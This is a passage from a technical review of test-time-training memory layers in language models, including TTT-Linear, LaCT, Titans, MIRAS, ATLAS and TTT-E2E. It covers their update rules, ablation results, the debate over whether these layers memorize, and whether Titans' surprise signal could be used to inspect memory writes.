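Now let the target be $(1,1,-1,-1)$, with a key of length 1 and a step size of 1. The plain delta rule would replace the old value completely. Here the write adds the target to the old $z$, giving $(2,0,0,-2)$, which LayerNorm turns into about $(1.41,0,0,-1.41)$. Writing the same key and target again brings the normalized read to about $(1.33,0.47,-0.47,-1.33)$. No step subtracted the old value, but the read moves towards the new one because the old value makes up a smaller part of the vector that LayerNorm rescales.

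Once training makes the gains unequal, part of the prediction can remain in the gradient. How much remains depends on how the gains align with the current activations. For $\hat z=(1,-1,1,-1)$, Hu compares squared gains of $(1,2,1,2)$ with squared gains of $(1,1,2,2)$. Both sets vary by the same amount, but the prediction cancels completely only with the first. How strongly a trained layer corrects its memory therefore can't be determined from the model file and has to be measured while the model runs.

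### What the added parts contributed

Sun and colleagues built TTT-Linear from linear attention, retraining a model with 125 million parameters after each change. Perplexity started at 15.23. Learned starting weights raised it by 0.04, but later versions wouldn't train stably without them. The LayerNorm and residual connection lowered it to 14.05, and the learned step size, added later, lowered it from 12.35 to 11.99. Placing the layer in Mamba's surrounding architecture, which includes short convolutions, lowered it to 11.09.

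The largest single improvement came from changing the weights at which the layer computes its gradients, which lowered perplexity by about 12%, from 14.05 to 12.35. In earlier versions, the layer computed every gradient in a 2,048-token text at the starting weights, so no write depended on earlier ones. After the change, it computed gradients in chunks of 16 tokens, using the weights from the end of the previous chunk, so writes depended on what the memory already contained. This is a broader change than adding a delta-rule correction, because under LayerNorm the current memory also affects the write through $P$ and $s$.

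TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP both kept improving to the end of the long-context comparison in which Mamba stopped improving halfway. With equal training computation, TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear on short contexts and better on long ones, which would be expected if a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store.

A later paper, *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from making the small model deeper. It compared many versions under the same conditions, with 160 million parameters and 2,000 tokens of context. A single matrix reached a loss of 3.038, and adding a nonlinear function after it gave 3.021. Two matrices with a nonlinear function between them did worse, at 3.124, and several deeper versions with normalization failed to train at all. The paper attributes these results to the way one function can be split between two layers. Doubling the first of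 two matrices and halving the second doesn't change the memory's output, but it does change the next gradient step, so outer training has to find a good split as well as good contents. These runs used short texts and chunks of 256 tokens, so they don't rule out the advantage of TTT-MLP on long texts.

### The evidence against memorization

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tested the memorization account on two other designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT's memory is also a small nonlinear network, and the paper tested it in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a smaller model that predicts how a scene looks from a new angle. ViTTT is an image classifier with 90 million parameters. Both designs use the dot-product loss $-v_t^{\top}f(k_t)$ as their inner loss, which has no squared error, so the memory has no target to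 overshoot.

They first increased the number of gradient steps per write in trained LaCT models. The inner loss fell, but performance got steadily worse on both language and scene tasks. They argue that if the layer worked by memorizing keys and values, a better fit should improve performance or at least not reduce it.

They also retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent, which raises the inner loss at every write. In another test, they read the memory with the key in place of the query. Neither change did much damage:

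| | Perplexity, language (lower is better) | Image quality, new views (dB) | Accuracy, classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layer | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Finally, plots of the scene model's keys and queries show that they occupy clearly different regions in every layer, so the small model receives queries unlike the keys it was trained on. Liu and colleagues conclude that its outputs can't be reliable retrievals.

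The evidence from extra steps is weaker than it looks. A lower dot-product loss can mean only that the memory stores the same item more strongly. LaCT limits the size of its weights by rescaling them after each write, so a stronger write for the newest text leaves less room for older text. The slow weights that read the memory were also trained with the usual number of steps. Liu and colleagues themselves offer this mismatch between training and use as the explanation, and it would also affect a real memory.

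The distance between keys and queries alone doesn't show that retrieval fails either. In a matrix memory, the output depends only on the query's dot products with the stored keys. If the stored keys are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the query $(1,0,5)$ is far from both but still returns exactly the value stored under the first key. LaCT's network is nonlinear, so this example doesn't carry over exactly.

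Reading with the key is harder to reconcile with retrieval, because these models can work without a separate query. But retrieval by content is still possible. If "car" appears a second time with a similar key, reading with that key can return what was stored the first time.

### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer another account, based on algebra. Suppose that the small model ends in a matrix $W$ with no bias, so that $f(x)=W\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers. The gradient of any inner loss with respect to $W$ is an outer product, because $W$ acts on $\phi(k_t)$ by ordinary multiplication. One gradient step gives

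$$W_t=W_{t-1}+u_t\,\phi_{t-1}(k_t)^{\top},\qquad u_t=-\eta_t\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(k_t)} .$$

The subscript on $\phi$ records that the earlier layers change too. Adding up all the writes and reading with the query gives

$$y_t=W_0\,\phi_t(q_t)+\sum_{i\le t}u_i\,\bigl(\phi_{i-1}(k_i)\cdot\phi_t(q_t)\bigr).$$

This is the formula for the additive matrix memory, with transformed keys and queries and $u_i$ as the stored value. For a dot-product loss, $u_i$ is $\eta_i v_i$. For a squared error, it is $\eta_i$ times the error at step $i$, so the stored value depends on everything written before. Momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps, only multiplies each $u_i$ by another factor.

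The layer resembles linear attention less closely than the paper's title suggests. Linear attention transforms keys and queries with the same fixed function, but here that function, $\phi$, changes with every write. A key from token 5 went through an early version of $\phi$, and a query at token 5,000 goes through a later one. The two versions are the same only if the layer writes just to its last matrix.

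LaCT also orthogonalizes each update, rescaling it to act about equally strongly in every direction it affects. Liu and colleagues apply this operation to each token's contribution separately. Orthogonalizing a sum gives a different matrix from summing the orthogonalized parts, so the rewriting of the full LaCT with momentum isn't exact. The theorem as stated doesn't cover TTT-Linear or TTT-MLP, because both apply LayerNorm after the last matrix.

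An experiment on LaCT shows how much these departures matter. Liu and colleagues removed the model's special parts one after another until only plain linear attention remained. The perplexities are for texts of 32,000 tokens, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LaCT as designed | 16.43 |
| Write only to the last matrix | 15.93 |
| Remove weight normalization | 16.31 |
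| Replace the network with one matrix | 16.23 |
| Use one step size for all tokens | 16.12 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 |
| Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 |

Plain linear attention is 0.37 worse than the original and 0.87 worse than the best version. Most of the degradation comes from removing orthogonalization, the operation the algebra handles least well. On the other two tasks, the reduced models stayed within 0.21 dB and 0.2 percentage points of the originals. LaCT's extra components evidently bring little benefit on these measures.

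Rewriting the layer as linear attention doesn't show that it has no memory, though. The additive matrix that stored the parking slots in the earlier example is linear attention, and querying it with the car returned slot 2. Sun and colleagues had already proved the equivalence in the simplest case, where a matrix memory starts at zero and all its gradients are taken there. They saw no conflict between this result and storing context. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) adopts a framework from Wang and colleagues in which linear attention, DeltaNet and ordinary attention all memorize pairs by regression and then retrieve them. The lay summary on the conference page for *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* is milder than the paper, calling the memory picture "incomplete".

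### Why gradient ascent can work

Hu shows why the gradient-ascent result doesn't rule out memorization when the layer uses a dot-product loss. The result looks like the strongest evidence against memorization because the layer makes its fit worse at every token, which seems to be the opposite of storing.

In the parking example, descent on $-v_t^{\top}Wk_t$ adds $v_tk_t^{\top}$ to the matrix, and ascent subtracts it. After the same writes, the ascent memory is the negative of the descent memory, so it stores the same facts with the opposite sign. Querying it for the car returns $(0,-1,0)$, and multiplying this by $-1$ in the next layer gives slot 2 again. Outer training can learn that minus sign as easily as any other weight.

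The argument also applies to memories with hidden layers. For a small model whose last matrix is $W$, the gradient for $W$ under the dot-product loss doesn't depend on $W$, while the gradient for the hidden layers changes sign when $W$ does. If one copy starts with $W$ and uses ascent, and another starts with $-W$ and uses descent, their hidden layers change in the same way and their last matrices remain exact negatives of each other. Negating the matrix that reads the result in one copy then makes the outputs identical. Hu checked the construction over 11 writes and found no difference between the outputs.

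The symmetry holds only if the last matrix has no bias, both copies use the same keys, values, queries and step sizes, and the optimizer treats a gradient and its negative alike. Ordinary momentum and weight normalization meet the last requirement. The reversal was only partial for ViTTT, one of the models in the original test, because the ascent option in its code reverses the gradients in one branch of the memory but not in the convolution branch.

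Since a memory and its negative can do the same job, models should perform equally well after retraining whether or not the layer memorizes. The proof shows that mirrored solutions exist, which is enough to make the test uninformative about whether the layer stores anything. Hu doesn't claim that the retrained models found such solutions.

With a plain squared error, descent and ascent are no longer equivalent, because descent shrinks the error at a key and ascent increases it with every write. Hu trained a small fast-weight classifier with this loss to distinguish eight classes using 12 labelled examples. Averaged over three runs, it reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Ascent still scored far above chance (12.5%), so outer training makes up for much of the damage.

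### Changing the write in trained models

None of this shows how much a trained TTT layer relies on its writes, so Hu changed the writes in released models without retraining them. Hu ran two TTT-Linear models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 49 windows of 2,048 tokens from *War and Peace*, resetting the memory before each window. That gave 100,303 predictions for each version of the write.

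The version without the prediction term replaces the error $y-(v_t-k_t)$ with $-(v_t-k_t)$. Another version also rescales each token's gradient to its original length, to check that a change in size isn't responsible for the effect. The frozen version makes no writes, and the last version reverses the writes.

| Write | Perplexity, 760M | Perplexity, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
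| Without the prediction term | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Without it, gradient length restored | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the fast weights raises perplexity more than fourfold in both models. The models have no attention layers, so apart from short convolutions, only the fast weights carry information from earlier text to the current prediction. Both sides would therefore have expected a large loss, since a linear-attention layer would also fail if its state stopped changing. The models were also never trained with frozen fast weights, so part of the increase may come from the unfamiliar condition rather than from missing information.

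Reversed writes do far more harm than no writes, which shows that the rest of the trained model depends on the direction of what the memory stores. This is consistent with the results from the ascent-trained models, which, unlike these models, had the chance to learn a matching readout.

Removing the prediction term raises perplexity by only about 3%, and rescaling the remaining gradient to its original length hardly changes that. The term was not negligible in the write itself, since its size was on average 0.27 times that of the whole gradient in the smaller model and 0.25 times in the larger one. The ratio was 0.32 in a TTT-MLP model with 760 million parameters, but Hu didn't measure the term's effect on perplexity there.

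The 3% can't be taken as the full value of error correction. Without the prediction term, the current memory still shapes each write through $P$ and $s$, and in the four-number example this influence alone moved a read towards a new value. The intervention also removes the contribution of LayerNorm's trained offset, which may have a separate effect. The intervention did little harm, or even helped, near the beginning of each window, and generally did more harm later. Old values that the model failed to clear would produce this pattern, but so would a disturbance that builds up over many writes.

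Hu names two limits of the test. It covers only one novel, which the models may have seen in training. It also includes no passage written so that an early fact changes later, and a novel may rarely require a model to revise what it stored.

The measured step sizes suggest that TTT-Linear could do poorly on a revision test. In a plain delta rule, $\eta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2$ is the fraction of an old value that one write removes. Its median lay between 0.001 and 0.042 across the layers of the two models. At 0.02, removing half of an old value takes about 34 writes to the same key. LayerNorm and writing in chunks change the dynamics, so this figure is not an estimate for TTT-Linear, but it is a reason to test whether one sentence saying that the car has moved is enough to replace the old location.

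### Whether the layers memorize

The February and October papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both are compatible with a layer that stores information from the text and relies heavily on it, but whose average predictions improve little from checking what it already holds. Liu and colleagues reduced LaCT to purely additive writes with only slightly worse results, and removing the prediction term from TTT-Linear made it only slightly worse on *War and Peace*. Tang and colleagues also found little difference when they trained models from scratch with each inner loss. At 160 million parameters, the squared error gave a loss of 3.0380 and the dot product 3.0383, and five paired runs at each of two sizes also showed only a marginal difference.

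Averages over ordinary text are a poor measure of the benefit of correction, because few tokens depend on a fact that has changed or on one stored item among many similar ones. In Gated DeltaNet-2, too, removing the subtraction lowered scores most on needle tests. Tang and colleagues also tested their models on finding answers in supplied documents, with mixed results. With 1.45 billion parameters, the squared-error models averaged about 35% and the dot-product models 33%. With 410 million, the dot-product models were ahead by about one percentage point.

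The inner loss is a poor gauge of what such a memory contains, since it can fall while the model gets worse. The sign of a stored value is also unreliable, because outer training may have produced a memory that stores everything negated. A trained probe can learn from its examples whether the values are negated. Copying a memory state between runs of the same model doesn't require knowing the sign, because both runs use the same slow weights that learned to read the memory.

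## Titans: writing more strongly when the input is surprising

Titans is a family of models from Google Research whose memory, like that of TTT-MLP, is a small network updated by gradient steps on a squared error. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) added a decay gate and momentum to these steps and combined the memory with attention in three ways. They call the gradient of the inner loss "surprise" because it is large when the memory's output is far from the value the layer computed for the token. The model already calculates this gradient, so logging it would show an inspector when the memory changed most, with little extra computation.

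### One write, step by step

The memory $M$ is a network with one or more layers. The layer scales each key to length 1, and its inner loss is the squared error behind the delta rule:

$$\ell_t(M)=\tfrac12\lVert M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2,$$

where the factor of ½, absent from the paper, only simplifies the arithmetic. The layer then changes every weight in $M$ by

$$S_t=\mu_tS_{t-1}-\eta_t\nabla\ell_t(M_{t-1}),\qquad M_t=\alpha_tM_{t-1}+S_t .$$

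The surprise is $\nabla\ell_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the memory's weights, and $S_t$ is the write. The step size $\eta_t$ sets how much the new gradient counts, the momentum factor $\mu_t$ sets how much of the previous write to repeat, and $\alpha_t$ is the decay gate. The layer computes all three from the current token. (The paper uses other symbols, and its $\alpha_t$ is the share forgotten, not the share kept.)

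Delta-rule memories already have surprise in this sense. If $M$ is a single matrix, the gradient is $(Mk_t-v_t)k_t^{\top}$, and its size equals the length of the error. Without momentum, the write is then almost the same as Gated DeltaNet's, except that Titans measures the error before the decay rather than after it. In a deeper memory, the size of the gradient also depends on the hidden activations and the weights above them, so two tokens with the same error can cause writes of different sizes. *Nested Learning*, the paper that introduced Titans' successor Hope, describes such gradients as prediction errors that vanish when the loss reaches its minimum.

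Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few strong writes, and the memory might then miss the rest of an important passage. A three-token example shows what momentum does. The memory is one row of two numbers that starts at $(10,0)$, and the gates stay at $\alpha=0.9$, $\mu=0.5$ and $\eta=0.5$.

| Token | Key | Value | Memory returns | Error | Write $S_t$ | Memory afterwards |
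|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | 10 | 10 | 0 | $(0,0)$ | $(9,0)$ |
| 2 | $(0,1)$ | 8 | 0 | 8 | $(0,4)$ | $(8.1,4)$ |
| 3 | $(1,0)$ | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | $(0.45,2)$ | $(7.74,5.6)$ |

The first token causes no surprise and no write, but decay still reduces the stored 10 to 9. With the same gates, Gated DeltaNet would have detected this loss and restored half of it. The second token is the surprising one, and half of its error goes into the memory immediately. At the third token, the new error adds only 0.45, while momentum adds another 2 under the second token's key.

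Momentum therefore stores more of the surprising token but not more of the tokens after it. The third token's own contribution is half its error, as it would be without momentum. The update rule doesn't directly capture relevant later information that isn't surprising in itself, although Google's summary of the work, *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), credits momentum with doing so. Outer training could produce this effect by teaching the layer to use a larger $\eta_t$ after a surprise.

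The momentum factor also has to suit the step size. Without decay or further errors, the writes from token 2 would be 4, 2, 1 and so on, adding up to the correct value of 8. With $\mu=0.9$ they would add up to 40.

### Joining the memory to attention

In the first arrangement, memory as context, the model cuts the text into segments. It computes queries from the new segment, uses them to read the memory, and places the results in front of the segment. Attention runs over the combined sequence, and the layer writes the output of attention to the memory. It then reads the updated memory and uses the result to gate the output. Attention can give little weight to the retrieved material when it isn't useful, and it also filters what gets written. The output of attention can contain something just read from the memory, which creates a loop. This matters for inspection because a write during segment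 9 may store again what came from segment 2.

The memory-as-gate design does not split the input into segments. The memory and a sliding-window attention layer, which covers only recent tokens, process the same input in parallel, and the model combines their outputs element by element. In the memory-as-layer design, the input goes through the memory first and then through sliding-window attention, as in many other hybrid models. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without any attention.

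All of these versions put a set of trained vectors, the persistent memory, at the start of the input. These vectors are slow weights, so an inspector can study them in the model file. Behrouz and colleagues intended them to hold knowledge about the task and absorb some of the excess attention that models often give to the first tokens. *Decision Titan* (2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, notes that Titans uses them in place of the feed-forward layers that follow attention in a transformer.

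### What each part contributes

Behrouz and colleagues removed one part at a time from the version without attention. The perplexity and reasoning figures match those of their 400-million-parameter models. The last column is the average over three needle tests at four text lengths.

| Version | Perplexity | Commonsense reasoning (%) | Needle tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory without attention | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
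| Linear instead of deep memory | 28.49 | 46.97 | 85.34 |
| No short convolution | 28.73 | 45.82 | 90.28 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| No decay | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |
| No persistent memory | 27.63 | 46.35 | 92.49 |
| With attention, memory as context | 26.67 | 48.65 | 97.95 |
| With attention, memory as gate | 25.70 | 48.60 | 96.70 |
| With attention, memory as layer | 25.91 | 47.87 | 96.91 |

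In needle-in-a-haystack tests, the memory's depth and decay matter most, and the persistent memory hardly matters. In a separate test of memories with one to four layers, deeper memories had lower perplexity at every text length but trained more slowly. By contrast, Tang and colleagues found that extra layers didn't help, though their texts had only 2,000 tokens.

The table doesn't include a model that ignores the error when writing, so it doesn't show whether surprise itself helps. The nearest comparison is in a later paper, *ATLAS*, in which Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a deep memory, a decay gate and the dot-product loss, whose gradient at the last layer doesn't depend on what that layer already stores. At 760 million parameters, this model had a WikiText perplexity of 23.12 and a commonsense average of 50.46%, compared with 20.04 and 51.56% for Titans without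 attention. It also lacks momentum, and removing momentum alone raised perplexity by about 7% in the ablation above, so ignoring the error can account for only part of the gap.

### Results on long texts

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 to 760 million parameters on 15 or 30 billion tokens, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. These are the needle scores at four times that length:

| Percentage recalled at 16K tokens | Pass-key | Number | Hardest variant |
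|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 71.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| TTT | 88.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Titans without attention | 96.2 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Titans, memory as context | 98.4 | 97.4 | 95.2 |

The memory without attention does far better than the older designs with a fixed-size state. Gated DeltaNet, the most similar design, is missing from this comparison. The ATLAS paper later reported that a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and attention scored 98.4% and 95.8% on the first two tests at 16,000 tokens. Much of the gap between the last row and the baselines may therefore come from adding attention.

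The differences on ordinary text are smaller. At 760 million parameters, Titans without attention averaged 51.5% on commonsense tasks, compared with 49.6% for Gated DeltaNet and 48.6% for a transformer. The best Titans hybrids averaged 52.5%, and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 51.4%.

The best-known result is on BABILong, where a small Titans model with memory as context outperformed GPT-4 and kept working on texts of over two million tokens. It also beat a Llama model that had about 70 times as many parameters and could search the text for relevant passages. Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for the benchmark, while GPT-4 was a general-purpose model without that training. The result shows that the memory can support this kind of task on very long texts, but not that a small Titans model reads long documents better than GPT-4 in general. In the NeurIPS 2025 conference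 abstract of *Titans*, Behrouz and colleagues more modestly call the models effective compared with baselines and leave out the two-million-token figure.

### An independent version, and a memory added afterwards

Google had not released code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited*. They had to decide several details that the original paper leaves open, such as whether to predict from all segments or only the last. They ran small tests on texts of 128 to 512 tokens, cut into chunks of mostly 32 to 128 tokens.

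When a text is cut into chunks, attention can't connect them, and the memory made up for part of that loss. In a film recommendation task, a score for how high the correct film ranked was 0.34 with attention alone and 0.44 with the full model, slightly below the 0.45 of a standard model that read the whole history at once. When the models filled in missing words in news articles, accuracy was 5.23% without the memory, 5.51% with it and 5.58% for a baseline that didn't split the text. All three models were very weak at predicting words, so the recommendation result is better evidence.

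Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and continued to update it on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further passes slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers, which compute the keys and values, no longer fitted the changing memory. The experiment tests whether updating the memory alone can produce a lasting improvement, not whether the memory can hold facts from the current text. The ATLAS paper uses the term "test-time memorization" because normally nothing carries over once the memory has been cleared.

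Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, added such a memory to a model that had never had one. They took Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open transformer, and limited the first four layers to attention within the current segment. They then gave these layers small three-layer memory networks to stand in for the missing attention to earlier segments. The method uses an exact property of softmax attention, whose output can be split into two parts:

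$$O=\lambda O_{\text{past}}+(1-\lambda)O_{\text{local}} .$$

Here $O_{\text{past}}$ is the attention output computed only over earlier segments, $O_{\text{local}}$ is the output over the current one, and $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier segments. Titan-Llama replaces $O_{\text{past}}$ with a read from the memory and uses a trained gate to estimate $\lambda$. Outer training updates only the added parts, about 1% of the parameters, and leaves the original weights frozen. Pan and Behrouz first considered training the memory to copy the missing attention output, but found this ineffective and used next-token prediction instead, so a read need not resemble what attention would have returned.

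They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about long stories (QuALITY) and patient records (LongHealth):

| Percentage correct | QuALITY | LongHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with full attention | 43.3 | 54.3 |
| First four layers local, no memory | 23.9 | 14.5 |
| First four layers local, with memory | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| All layers local, no memory | 26.8 | 15.8 |
| All layers local, with memory | 35.2 | 32.3 |

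The memory recovers most of the loss on QuALITY and about two thirds of it on LongHealth. Some of the gain may come from the added parts' training, which included QuALITY's training questions. On RULER's single-needle tests at 4,000 tokens, the score is 10.7% without the memory and 97.3% with it.

In this main version, however, the later layers can still attend to the whole text. When Pan and Behrouz removed that access, the memory became the only way to carry information between segments, and the model could no longer retrieve needles reliably. The 97.3% therefore doesn't measure how many facts the memory holds. In the main version, the memory seems to give the later layers input they can use, and their attention does much of the retrieving. Someone who inspected only the added memory could easily overestimate how much it contributes to an answer.

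### MIRAS: four choices behind every memory

Titans differs from the earlier designs in several ways. MIRAS, a framework from the same group at Google, makes such comparisons easier by describing each memory through four choices: the structure that stores the information, the inner loss (which MIRAS calls attentional bias), the retention gate (which limits how much a write can change the memory), and the optimization method.

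| Design | Structure | Inner loss | Decay gate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | matrix | dot product | no | gradient step |
| Gated DeltaNet | matrix | squared error | yes | gradient step |
| TTT-MLP | two-layer network | squared error | no | gradient step |
| Titans | network | squared error | yes | gradient step with momentum |
| Yaad | network | Huber loss | yes | gradient step |
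| ATLAS | network | squared error over a window | yes | Muon |

MIRAS treats forgetting as a penalty that the layer weighs against fitting the new token. *It's All Connected* (2025), the paper that introduced the framework, derives the kind of forgetting used in Titans from two such penalties. One grows with the distance from the old memory and the other with the size of the new one. If $g$ is the gradient at the old memory and $c$ the strength of the second penalty, the layer chooses the $M$ that minimizes

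$$g\cdot M+\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert M-M_{t-1}\rVert^2+\frac c2\lVert M\rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $M_t=(M_{t-1}-\eta g)/(1+\eta c)$, which is a gradient step followed by shrinking. Other penalties give other kinds of forgetting. Of the paper's three new models, Memora uses a penalty that makes its memory behave like a set of probabilities, and Moneta changes the inner loss to a different power of the error.

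The inner loss also determines how surprise is measured. Under a squared error, an error of 80 causes a write ten times as large as an error of 8. The Huber loss in Yaad is quadratic for small errors and linear beyond a threshold, so with a threshold of 2, both errors cause a write of the same size. With a dot-product loss and a matrix memory, the size of the gradient depends only on the lengths of the key and value, so a fact the memory already holds produces as much surprise as a new one with key and value of the same lengths.

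### ATLAS: writing from a window of tokens

In Titans, each new gradient comes from one token. ATLAS instead computes it from the last $c$ tokens together, with the inner loss

$$\sum_{i=t-c+1}^{t}\gamma_i\,\lVert M(k_i)-v_i\rVert^2 .$$

The layer computes the weights $\gamma_i$ from the input. These weights lie between 0 and 1, and the layer can use them to leave out irrelevant tokens. With a window of one token and ordinary momentum, the update is the same as the Titans update.

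A wider window reduces interference for the same reason that the Mesa layer's loss over all past tokens does. In the earlier two-key example, a window that covers both tokens moves the memory towards $(10,-1.25)$, where it returns both values correctly.

ATLAS changes two other things. It expands each key with products of its own entries, which raises the number of keys that a matrix memory can keep apart. It also uses Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each update much as LaCT does. Behrouz and colleagues tested these changes separately:

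| Version of ATLAS | Perplexity | Commonsense reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 19.97 | 52.77 |
| Window of one token | 21.98 | 49.26 |
| No key expansion | 22.14 | 50.57 |
| Without Muon | 19.65 | 52.56 |

The window and the expanded keys both matter, while Muon makes little difference on these measures. The window's effect may look larger than it is, because the one-token version scores below Titans (51.56%). This suggests the other parts don't work well together without the window.

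Titans and ATLAS perform about equally on BABILong up to one million tokens. At ten million, Titans' accuracy falls, while ATLAS stays above 80%. On questions that require finding details in supplied text, ATLAS averages 43.7%, Titans 42.3% and a transformer 53.6%, so ATLAS's wider window closes little of the gap between Titans and the transformer.

The window makes writes harder to trace because one write can contain contributions from all $c$ tokens, and each token can contribute to $c$ writes. To divide a change among the tokens that caused it, an inspector would need the weights $\gamma_i$ as well as the gradients.

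### Surprise as an inspection signal

A log for Titans should contain the sizes of the gradient and the write, along with the gates, because a large gradient can accompany a small write, and the reverse. In the three-token run, the error falls from 8 to 0.9 between the second and third tokens, but the write only halves, because momentum is still adding the second token's content. A very surprising token with a step size near zero adds almost nothing to the memory. Even a strong write may have decayed by the time the model answers a question.

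Like TTT-Linear, Titans computes all the gradients in a chunk from the same earlier memory state, so a fact that appears twice in one chunk looks equally new both times. Later methods such as TNT try to improve on this compromise.

Google's *Titans + MIRAS* article describes a large gradient as a sign that the input is "unexpected and important". "Unexpected" is roughly right, provided that it refers to the memory's error and not to the model's next-token prediction. But a large gradient doesn't imply that the input is important. The same article recommends Yaad for being less sensitive to outliers such as a single typo, which is surprising but worthless. Conversely, if a text states twice that the car is in slot 2, the second mention may cause little surprise, even though the question at the end depends on that fact.

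*On Memory* (2025) suggests one reason why Titans memories did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality in models that predict the next frame of a video. These models need recent frames more than unusual ones, but Titans memories write more strongly when the input is surprising.

Surprise doesn't identify what was written either, since two tokens with gradients of the same size can store entirely different things. Storing a fact also doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a very small Titans model on 10 to 50 facts. The training loss indicated that the model had stored them all, but when asked to produce the answer, it completed only 0 to 40% correctly. The paper promotes a competing method and gives few details of the test, so the exact figures deserve little weight. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)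 argues that memories like Titans fail when an auditor has to trace an output to its source, but it too promotes a rival approach, and it doesn't test this claim.

A search up to October 2026 found no published study that tests Titans' surprise as an inspection signal. The closest is *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), which critically re-examines a model that used a similar signal. That model used the memory's reconstruction loss to decide which tokens to store exactly. The re-examination found that the loss depended on a token's position, because the memory has to process some text before its errors become informative. The paper describes this finding as directly relevant to Titans. Anyone using surprise to inspect Titans would at least have to compare each token with others at a similar distance from the last reset.

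*Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from earlier work, in which prediction error separated new inputs from known ones with a score of 0.966, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That error came from a predictor on top of a frozen network, not from a memory that changes as it reads. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) uses surprise to control a store of separate examples. It avoids a Titans-style memory because later updates can erase what such a memory holds.

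It would be fairly simple to test on Titans whether surprise can be used to find the writes that matter. An experimenter could place known facts in long texts, rank the tokens by surprise, and run each text again without the highest-ranked writes. If the model then failed on the planted facts but still answered other questions, those writes were the ones that mattered for recalling the facts. Ranking by surprise would also have to work better than ranking tokens by how improbable they were under the model's own next-token prediction, which an inspector can compute without looking at the memory.

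## TTT-E2E: updating the model's own feed-forward layers

TTT-E2E stores information about a text in some of the transformer's own feed-forward layers, the small networks that follow attention in each block and process every token separately. It has no keys or extra network, unlike Titans and the TTT layers, which store values under keys in a network built for that purpose. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) took a transformer whose attention covers only recent tokens and let it continue ordinary training while it reads. At regular intervals, the model takes a gradient step on its next-token loss over the text it has just read, which changes the weights of those feed-forward layers. The difference between their current and starting weights is what the model has stored about the text.

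### Which weights change, and when

Attention covers the latest 8,192 tokens, and the model makes a write after every 1,024. If $\ell_t(W)$ is the loss on token $t$ with fast weights $W$, the write after chunk $i$ is

$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\frac{\eta}{1024}\sum_{t\in\text{chunk }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1}).$$

The model processes the whole chunk with the weights it had before the chunk began, so the feed-forward layers don't yet contain any information from the chunk's earlier tokens. Attention has to supply that information, so the attention window must be at least as long as a chunk. The model follows the same schedule when generating text, training on its own output once it has produced 1,024 tokens.

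TTT-E2E updates feed-forward layers in only the last quarter of the model's blocks. In the 760-million-parameter model, this means updating 88 million parameters in the last 6 of 24 blocks. Tandon and colleagues keep the attention, embedding and normalization layers fixed because updating them made the outer training unstable. Each updated block also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in training. When they updated only one or three blocks, the model fell behind full attention as texts got longer. Updating six blocks kept it level with full attention, and updating twelve helped little more.

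### Training the starting weights

Dynamic evaluation is an old method that starts with an ordinarily trained model and takes gradient steps on the text being read. Tandon and colleagues tried it on a tiny transformer without attention, where the updates were the only memory, and it barely helped. The same steps worked almost as well as full attention after outer training had trained the starting weights for such updates.

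The preparation treats every training text as if it were a test text. The model reads it chunk by chunk, updates itself, and adds up the losses it incurred along the way. Outer training then adjusts the starting weights $W_0$ to reduce that total. With two chunks and one write between them, the total is $\ell_1(W_0)+\ell_2(W_1)$, where $W_1=W_0-\eta\nabla\ell_1(W_0)$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

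$$\nabla\ell_1(W_0)+\bigl(I-\eta H_1\bigr)\nabla\ell_2(W_1).$$

$H_1$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_1$ at $W_0$. It appears because changing the starting weights also changes the gradient that the write uses.

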